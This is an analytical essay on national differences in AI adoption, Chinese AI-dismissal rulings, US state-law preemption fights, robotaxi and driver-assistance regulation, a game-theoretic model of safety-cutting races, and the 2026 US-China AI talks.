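Microsoft attributes the UAE's lead to early planning. The government appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, published a strategy covering nine sectors and used AI in public services, so residents were used to it. Microsoft's account does not describe the government overriding any opposition. The explanation may be right, but Microsoft is not neutral, since it says it will have invested $15.2 billion in the country between 2023 and 2029.

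Singapore is also a city, so comparing it with whole countries makes its AI adoption look stronger than it should. Within the United States, Anthropic found that Washington, D.C., used Claude 3.82 times as much as expected for its population. Washington or Oslo might be a fairer comparison.

### What held assistants back

In South Korea the main obstacle to AI use seems to have been the models' poor Korean. The share of people using AI there was 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025, and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports 40.6 percent a year later. Microsoft thinks better Korean was one cause of the rise. On South Korea's university entrance exam, the OpenAI model behind the original free ChatGPT scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. Microsoft also credits a fashion for turning photographs into cartoons and a set of government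 policies. All three came within months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate, but a model that reads Korean badly would have put people off under any government.

The Chinese government initially withheld permission for companies to offer chatbots to the general public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not offer it in China. New rules required Chinese companies to put their chatbots through a security assessment, and Baidu and several others could not open theirs to everyone until the end of August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's launch. Chinese models were also weaker then, so the need for permission was not the only cause of the delay. Democracies have restricted chatbots too. Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023.

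The largest jump in Chinese use came later, when the official count of users roughly doubled in six months, from 249 million at the end of 2024 to 515 million in June 2025. DeepSeek released a strong model with a free app in January 2025, so quality and price were probably holding people back by then.

### AI Plus and its targets

In August 2025 China's State Council published the "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for adoption of what it calls new-generation smart terminals, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. (An agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.) The plan doesn't explain how to calculate the adoption rate.

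A smart terminal can be a phone, a car or a pair of glasses. If owning one counts as adoption, China could reach 70 percent simply because people replace their old phones, even if many never use the AI in the new ones. If only regular business use counts, 70 percent by 2027 looks very hard to reach.

| Source | Firms covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| China's industry ministry, January 2026 | Manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan | More than 30% |
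| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with 10 or more employees | 20% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with 50 to 249 employees | 30% |
| US Census Bureau, late 2025 | Firms with employees | About 18% |

The Chinese threshold, about $2.8 million in revenue, leaves out the smallest firms, which use AI least. European firms with 50 to 249 employees are therefore a better match than the EU average, and they use AI at about the same rate as the Chinese firms. But the definitions of AI differ, and the Chinese ministry was reporting on a policy it is responsible for carrying out.

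China's National Data Administration also reported that the country's AI models processed about 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day in June 2025, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. Usage grew very fast, but token counts don't measure how many people or firms were involved, because one company running agents all day can use as many tokens as the residents of a small town.

State authority has its clearest effect inside the state's own institutions. By the spring of 2025, at least 300 Chinese hospitals had begun using DeepSeek's models for diagnosis and other medical decisions. Patients had no say in the adoption. Researchers, some of them from Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned in the medical journal *JAMA* that the models could give plausible but wrong answers. The Pentagon's 30-day order, described in the first section, is a comparable case in a democracy.

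Private employers often adopt AI more slowly than their workers do. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) describes a Microsoft survey in which 78 percent of Singapore's AI users felt an urgent need to adapt to it, but only 24 percent thought their company's leaders clearly agreed on an AI strategy. Singapore's own statistics show that only 14.5 percent of its small and medium-sized firms used AI in 2024. Neither figure has much to do with public resistance. Firms have to reorganize work, check results and protect data before an assistant changes much, and a government can't bring that about by decree in thousands of private offices.

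### Enthusiasm and use

People in Asia are more enthusiastic about AI than people in North America and Europe. The polling company Ipsos found this again in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, and Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* describes the same difference.

Enthusiasm and use don't go together, though. The second column below comes from a 2024 Ipsos survey that asked whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and the third comes from Microsoft.

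| | See more benefits than drawbacks, 2024 | Used generative AI, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 16.4% |
| Indonesia | 80% | 14.1% |
| Thailand | 77% | 12.4% |
| Canada | 40% | 37.3% |
| United States | 39% | 31.3% |
| Netherlands | 36% | 42.1% |

These six countries had the highest and lowest scores in the survey, so they exaggerate the pattern, and China's use is probably higher than shown. Even so, the Dutch were the least enthusiastic and used AI the most. Ipsos also surveys people online, so its respondents in Indonesia and Thailand are more urban and better educated than the general population. The survey mostly misses people who would have no use for an assistant or no way to reach one.

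In the UAE, high trust in AI does coincide with high use. Microsoft cites the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, in which about 67 percent of people there trusted AI, against 32 percent in the United States. It is unclear whether the trust or the use came first, since people who use an assistant every day may come to trust it.

Respondents in an autocracy may also hide their doubts. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick tested this in China with list experiments, published in *The China Quarterly* in 2024. In a list experiment, one group sees a few harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.4, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has had to admit it. When asked directly, more than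 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party, while the list experiments put support between 50 and 70 percent.

Expressing an opinion about chatbots is much less dangerous than expressing one about the party, so people are probably more candid about chatbots. However, AI is a national priority, and some respondents may treat a question about it as a question about the government. If a fifth of the 83 percent gave that answer only out of caution, China would still be at 66 percent, far above the United States. Indonesians, who have much less reason to fear a pollster, gave nearly the same answer as the Chinese.

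Public enthusiasm for AI, if it were real, would leave the state no resistance to override, but this hardly matters for assistants. The Dutch used them despite their doubts, because people who disliked AI couldn't stop their neighbors from trying it. Public opinion has more effect where people can vote on something, such as a data center, or where using AI puts someone out of work.

### Dismissals blamed on AI

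Fear of losing work is the main source of resistance to assistants in China, as it was among Wuhan's taxi drivers. Officials have reason to take this fear seriously, since unemployment among non-students aged 16 to 24 was 18.9 percent in August 2025 and 12.7 million new graduates were due to look for work in 2026. Under the AI Plus plan, officials are to assess the risk to jobs and steer innovation toward fields that create them. In January 2026 the labor ministry promised a policy document on AI and employment.

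Workers have also taken legal action. In China, a labor dispute must go to arbitration before a court will hear it. The Hangzhou case from the first section concerned a quality supervisor named Zhou, who earned 25,000 yuan a month at a technology company. When AI took over much of his work, the company offered him a job at 15,000 yuan, then dismissed him for refusing it. Zhou won at arbitration and in two courts. Jumali (2026), in *AI Gantikan Pekerjaan, Perusahaan China Justru Kena Denda Rp686 Juta*, a report on an Indonesian news site, puts the award in such a case at 686 million rupiah, roughly 260,000 yuan or more than ten months of Zhou's pay.

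The law behind these rulings lets an employer dismiss someone when "objective circumstances" have changed so much that the contract can't continue, but only after trying to agree on new terms. The courts decided that adopting AI is the company's own choice, so it doesn't count as such a change. A worker whose dismissal is unlawful can ask for the job back or take double the normal severance pay.

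A company that replaced an employee earning 20,000 yuan a month with software costing 5,000 would save 15,000 yuan a month. If the employee had five years' service, a lawful dismissal would cost 120,000 yuan, made up of one month's pay for each year of service and another month's pay in place of notice. The company would recover that in 8 months. An unlawful dismissal would cost 200,000 yuan, which would take about 13 months to recover. The extra five months will deter some employers but not many, unless the worker insists on returning to the job.

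Chinese law also allows mass layoffs after a major technological change if the employer first tries to alter the contracts, explains the plan to the union or staff, and reports it to the local labor bureau. The bureau has no formal veto, but few managers would go ahead if it objected. The rulings may therefore do more to alert officials to layoffs than to prevent them.

The New York Times' *AI大国を目指す中国が｢AIリストラ｣を許さない理由* (2026, in Japanese) treats the rulings as a sign of what the government wants. This is a reasonable reading, because Chinese courts answer to the party and publish selected decisions to guide other judges. But those decisions don't strictly bind other courts, and the law is still unsettled. Zhang's South China Morning Post report, *Surge in AI-related court cases* (2026), describes growing calls for a single legal framework for AI and says the State Council announced in May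 that it was working on comprehensive legislation.

Chinese workers still worry about losing their jobs to AI. Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, reported for NPR that they are vulnerable because top leaders are pushing AI adoption while the economy is sluggish. The government is telling companies to adopt AI as fast as they can but not to dismiss the workers it replaces.

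Most American employers face no such rule, since they can dismiss staff for almost any reason. The Chinese state has more power to override workers, but on this point it gives them more protection. That protection probably hasn't slowed the use of assistants much. France, Spain and the Netherlands also make dismissal harder than the United States does, and Microsoft estimates that AI use in all three is at least ten points higher than in the United States. Protection against dismissal matters more for the adoption of software that does a whole job than for assistants that help people do theirs.

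The rulings also cover only people who have an employment contract. They don't protect a courier who works through an app without one, or a graduate whom a company never hires because an assistant now does the junior work. An employer who wants fewer staff can stop recruiting and wait for people to leave, which takes longer than a layoff but gives nobody grounds to sue.

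## Competition between states and safety rules

Chinese officials have repeatedly slowed AI down to keep drivers and office workers calm, and China's largest robotaxi service and AI data centers trail their American counterparts. Many American politicians and companies still describe China as a rival that nothing holds back, and they cite it as a reason to relax rules at home. Their argument has four steps:

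1. Governments that can ignore their critics, above all China's, will put AI into use faster.
2. The country that puts AI into use first will gain a lasting advantage in wealth and military power.
3. Safety rules are what slow AI down in open societies.
4. Open societies must therefore loosen their safety rules or fall behind.

The cases so far give the first step limited support. Even if that step is true, the conclusion does not follow if an early lead fades or if something other than safety rules is holding AI back.

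### How wide adoption raises national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has the best-developed theory of why adoption matters. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding (2024) argues that a country benefits more from adopting a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it first, because the gains are spread across many industries. Economists use the term for technologies that keep improving for a long time, find uses in many industries, and deliver their full benefit only when those industries develop things to go with them. Electricity, for example, raised productivity a great deal once owners had reorganized their factories around it.

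The main example in Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is the United States between 1870 and 1914, when its economy grew faster than Britain's or Germany's. Ding attributes this growth to the spread of machine tools through almost every branch of American industry, rather than to leadership in new industries such as electricity and chemicals. These tools cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts for products such as sewing machines and guns. Ding treats Japan in the 1980s as the opposite case. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but its companies were slower to adopt computers across the economy, and it never overtook the United States.

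The history of a few great powers over two centuries cannot prove Ding's theory. The United States also had a huge home market, plenty of land and mass immigration, which may help explain its rise. But if Ding is even partly right, a country where AI spreads slowly has reason to worry.

In 2024 Ding thought China was behind the United States in spreading AI through its economy. Most companies get AI through cloud services, and more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. In 2020 fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their work. China also had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and its universities and companies published far less research together.

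Ding's list of obstacles includes the government's own controls but not public resistance. Censorship and rules on where companies store data cut small firms off from foreign cloud services. Draft rules in April 2023 required AI developers to verify that their training data was true, which is nearly impossible for text collected from the whole internet. The government later relaxed some of these rules. The controls that help the Chinese state prevent opposition had also slowed the technology it wanted to spread.

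### Whether China still lags

Much of Ding's evidence was several years old, and Chinese use of AI has grown fast since. China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) reports that China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, 142 percent more than a year earlier. It puts use at 42.8 percent in China and 54.6 percent in the United States. The Chinese figure is a share of the whole population, including small children, while the American one appears to come from the survey of 18- to 64-year-olds described in the last section. The upper limit on use among Chinese people aged 15 to 64, calculated as in the last section, would now be about 62 percent, so the American lead may have disappeared.

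The same newsletter cites an estimate that the share of Chinese industrial firms using AI rose from 9.6 to 47.5 percent in one year. The industry ministry's figure, from January 2026, was just over 30 percent of larger manufacturers, so part of that jump probably comes from differences in which firms researchers asked and what they counted as use.

Some of China's advantages in AI diffusion do not depend on overriding public resistance. "Super apps" such as WeChat, which combine messaging, payments and shopping, give Chinese companies an existing way to bring AI to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*. But when an AI agent called OpenClaw became popular, several Chinese schools banned it and the authorities barred state-owned enterprises from using it. In May 2026 three government agencies issued guidance that encourages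 the safe use of agents and describes 19 situations for using them.

China is also still short of computing power. Its best models trail the leading American ones by about seven months, according to an Epoch AI comparison cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to a House committee in April 2026 that the United States "would hold the decisive advantage" if everything came down to computing power and the race to artificial general intelligence.

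Some Americans now want to copy China's emphasis on practical use. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes such a proposal by Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Kevin Frazier, an editor at Lawfare. It also cites Mike Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, who asks whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line." A country could do this without weakening its safety rules, by training more people and helping small firms adopt AI. CSIS thinks the contrast between the two countries is real but hides harder questions about industrial policy and capital markets.

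### How long an early lead lasts

Suppose AI eventually raises a country's yearly output by 10 percent, in even steps over ten years, and one country starts two years before another. The early starter's gain is 2 percentage points larger for most of that time. After twelve years the late starter has caught up, having lost output worth about a fifth of one year's total. This is a large loss, but it does not permanently change which country is richer.

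The lead will last only if something makes it grow. Companies that use AI early might learn things that latecomers can't copy, or win foreign customers who then find it hard to switch. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute warns that China's AI-using firms will move faster and produce more cheaply than their competitors. Falling behind in military technology could matter more than falling behind in shopping apps, because a war may come before the late starter catches up.

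Technology also crosses borders. BOFIT notes that Siemens and other European firms have experimented with Chinese open models, so they can benefit from China's work without adopting its politics. Dubai started late with robotaxis and imported them.

Moving fast has drawbacks. Scott Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that spreading AI through all of Chinese society could produce enormous growth but also speed up social unrest. A government that fears unrest might then slow diffusion, as the Chinese government already has with robotaxis.

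The lead would be most likely to last if AI took over much of the work of improving AI, because the leading country might then pull further ahead every month. But that would favor the country with the best models and the most chips, which on current evidence is the United States, over the country with the most delivery robots.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race of this kind, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

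A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each settles on

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Suppose two teams, with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both start at complete safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. Winning instead of losing is worth 1 to the team, so this raises its expected value by about 0.01. The cut also creates a 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. The team therefore gains about 0.005 overall, and the other team has the same incentive to cut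 safety.

As both teams keep cutting safety, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI works less often. At *s* = 0.5, a team gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 from another cut and loses the same amount, so both stop. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent. If enmity is only 0.5, winning instead of losing is worth half as much, so the gain from even the first cut is 0.005, equal to the loss. Neither team has a reason to begin, and the risk stays at zero.

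Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more. With two teams and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity means less risk in every column. Risk increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. A team that knows it is weak takes chances because it would probably lose otherwise, and a leading team that knows its rival is close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. More teams usually increase the risk too. With enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk rises from zero to 60 percent when there are five teams.

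### Why the model fits robotaxis and cameras poorly

The model has a single winner and a disaster that harms everyone equally, but neither is true of robotaxis. Waymo and Apollo Go can both succeed, and a city that waits two years can still have a service. Baidu lost months of business in Wuhan because of the outage there, while Waymo's customers were unaffected.

In the model, taking fewer precautions always improves a team's chance of winning. But Cruise, which expanded quickly in San Francisco, lost its permits and then its business after it handled one accident badly. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly objected that teams have a reason to be careful if a technology has to be safe to work at all. The commenter also suggested adding a government regulator, which the original model leaves out. A regulator matters a great deal for robotaxis, because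 a company that loses its permit earns nothing.

The argument for loosening safety rules to compete with other states is even weaker for police facial recognition cameras. London's police gain nothing by installing them before Shenzhen's police do, and the people the software wrongly flags are in London. A British government that removed limits on facial recognition would expose its own public to more mistakes without weakening China.

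The model much better describes companies or states racing to build the most powerful AI systems, as its designers intended. Even there, it supports reducing enmity and agreeing on precautions, because racing produces the danger.

### Appeals to China in the fight over state laws

American politicians use the race argument mostly in the debate over preemption, or whether Congress should stop the states from making their own AI laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption, warning that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing." The administration's AI action plan, published that July, was titled *Winning the Race*. In November, President Trump made the link more bluntly than OpenAI had, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race" (Jung 2026, *Compromise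 Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

Congress has not accepted the argument for preempting state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed the moratorium, calling it "far too blunt an instrument." Republican lawmakers tried again in November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Congress also left preemption out of the annual defense bill. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) gives this as the reason the administration stopped waiting for Congress and issued an executive order.

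That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order described the United States as being in "a race with adversaries for supremacy." An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. This one also made exceptions for child safety laws, some data center laws, and states' own purchases and use of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*.

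The nearest thing to a compromise was a draft law that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. It would set national rules and block state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the administration published its own proposal against state AI laws. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which Colorado had already repealed. By late September the only AI measure that Congress seemed likely to pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs (News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'*, 2026).

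Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. From January they will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and they now have 30 of the 50 governorships, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Lau and colleagues expect that states may act faster than Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law.

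Preemption would do little to speed deployment if the laws it removes are not what slows AI. Rules about biased hiring software may burden the companies that sell it, but there is little evidence that they have kept Americans from using AI assistants. Local refusals to allow data centers matter more, and the order largely leaves them in place.

The administration's chip policy is also inconsistent with its warnings. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted deliveries of its H200. A shortage of chips limits China more than difficulty getting permission to build, so these sales would probably help China deploy AI more than any state law has hindered the United States. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent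 on American technology.

The US has already loosened one safety rule, citing competition with China. Since 2021, its road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. In April 2025 the agency narrowed the rule, so that a driver-assistance crash no longer has to be reported if the worst result is a car that needs towing. Announcing the change, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that "we're in a race with China to out-innovate." Carmakers now have less paperwork and regulators have less information about how often the systems fail, but nobody had shown that the reports were delaying any car.

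### What Americans tell pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll published in October, found that 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In a November NBC exit poll, which Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choices.

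These questions did not ask people to weigh caution against losing to China, the choice that advocates of preemption describe. Two earlier surveys came closer. One was a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's technological position. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9 percent preferred speed.

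The other survey, by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, appeared in TIME's *U.S. Voters Value Safe AI Development Over Racing Against China, Poll Shows* (2024). Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful option as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made it sound like a way of beating China. Neutral wording would probably have produced a smaller majority. A real crisis with China could also change people's minds quickly.

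A democracy that loosened its safety rules against the wishes of most voters would be doing what it accuses its rivals of doing. Opponents could respond at the next election or county zoning hearing, as they already have on data centers.

### Cutting corners and stopping quickly

One common view is that governments without independent critics cut corners on safety, and its defenders can cite the Wenzhou train crash. Another is that such governments can stop a dangerous technology faster because companies can't delay them in court. China's 2026 freeze on robotaxi permits is an example. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) contrasts the freeze with the United States, which has no federal law on the safety of driverless cars. Bills to create one failed in 2017 and 2021, and a new bill was still a draft in May 2026. Gioino also mentions a Waymo car that blocked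 ambulances in Austin during an active shooting.

American states can act quickly. California barred Waymo from its freeways within a week of the November construction-zone incident. But a company that leaves a strict state can expand in a lenient one.

Driver assistance is a better test, because far more people use it. These systems steer and brake on the highway but need a driver to watch the road. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 sedan hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui, killing three university students. According to Xiaomi, the car had been steering itself at 116 km/h and warned the driver about two seconds before the crash.

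At a meeting on April 16, the industry ministry told about 60 representatives of carmakers and suppliers not to advertise such systems as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving," not to test unfinished software on customers, and to get official approval before sending out certain updates. In September it published a draft of a mandatory national standard, planned for 2027, that would require cars to check that drivers keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. The ministry also allowed more automation, approving China's first two Level 3 cars in December 2025, each for limited roads and speeds.

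California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading advertising for similar systems in July 2022, and a judge ruled against the company only in December 2025. The Chinese state was years faster, but it had also let the advertising run for years, and the ministry acted only after three deaths had made national news.

Governments need news of failures to know when to stop a rollout. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that a free press and opposition parties give the best early warning of a famine. During China's famine of 1958–61, Sen wrote, officials believed the country had 100 million tons more grain than it did, because local reports were false and no newspaper could contradict them. The same reasoning applies to a faulty car or a biased camera. Local officials who promised a successful rollout have reason to hide its failures, and censorship silences the people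 who would otherwise expose them.

China's leaders know about this problem and have partial remedies. Chatham House cites political scientist Jessica Teets, who found that state-managed civil society groups have helped the party spot pressing problems. Carrozza and colleagues add that a post can spread within hours, before censors reach it, and that deleting it can alert people that something has happened. In the Xiaomi case, victims' relatives and other users spread the story online, and the company published its data within three days.

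The state then made such warnings riskier. In September 2025, the same month as the draft standard, six government agencies began a three-month campaign against "online chaos" in the car industry. It covered both false advertising by carmakers and malicious attacks on them, and a driver who posts a video of a failing car may not know whether it will count as an attack. Baidu and the ministries have also not published the cause of the Wuhan outage, so engineers at other companies cannot check their own cars for the same fault.

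Open societies also ignore warnings, as California did when it let Cruise expand despite the San Francisco fire department's complaints. But the complaints were public, which helped regulators, journalists and lawyers act within weeks of the accident.

### Chinese robotaxis under European rules

Chinese robotaxi companies have sought approval in Europe, where the rules are among the strictest, which suggests that strict rules do not necessarily leave a country behind. WeRide received a Swiss permit in November 2025 for driverless cars in the Furttal, a valley near Zurich. Baidu agreed with PostBus, Switzerland's public bus company, to bring its Apollo Go robotaxi service to the east of the country, starting with mapping and tests and opening to the public by early 2027. Baidu also announced plans with the American company Lyft to operate in Germany and Britain, and Pony.ai has tested in Luxembourg.

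Germany allows driverless cars only in areas that authorities have approved, and a human supervisor must be able to switch them off remotely. European Union rules also limited manufacturers to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. Companies accepted these conditions because European fares are high. A car that meets them can also be sold in places with looser rules, so strict markets can raise standards elsewhere. But exports of surveillance systems can spread weak safeguards, because the governments that buy them often want fewer limits on them.

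European safety rules have drawbacks. Europe's robotaxi services are small and late. European companies have also not built a rival to Waymo or Apollo Go, but money and engineering probably explain that better than safety rules do, since Waymo developed under California's demanding permit requirements.

American companies face even less of this pressure at home. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule bars cars with Chinese automated-driving software from the US market, starting with model year 2027. Apollo Go therefore could not take passengers from Waymo in Phoenix, no matter how much China loosened its rules.

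### The talks of autumn 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss an alternative to racing each other. When Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Marina Yue Zhang (2026), who studies China's technology policy at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote that neither side could risk conceding leadership in AI. Zhang thought the question was whether they could keep the rivalry from becoming a permanent technological split.

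After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

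Such talks could reduce enmity, which in the racing model lowers the risk at every level of knowledge. An incident channel would also give each side some of the warnings that censorship or company secrecy now holds back. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but news of a rival's accidents gives both sides a reason to be careful.

An unwritten agreement is hard to enforce, and each government can still tell its companies that the other is cheating. The talks are also about the most powerful systems and the military, where both sides fear a disaster that would cross borders. Neither government has much reason to negotiate over the other's robotaxis, police cameras or zoning hearings, because most of the harm falls on the people who live with them.
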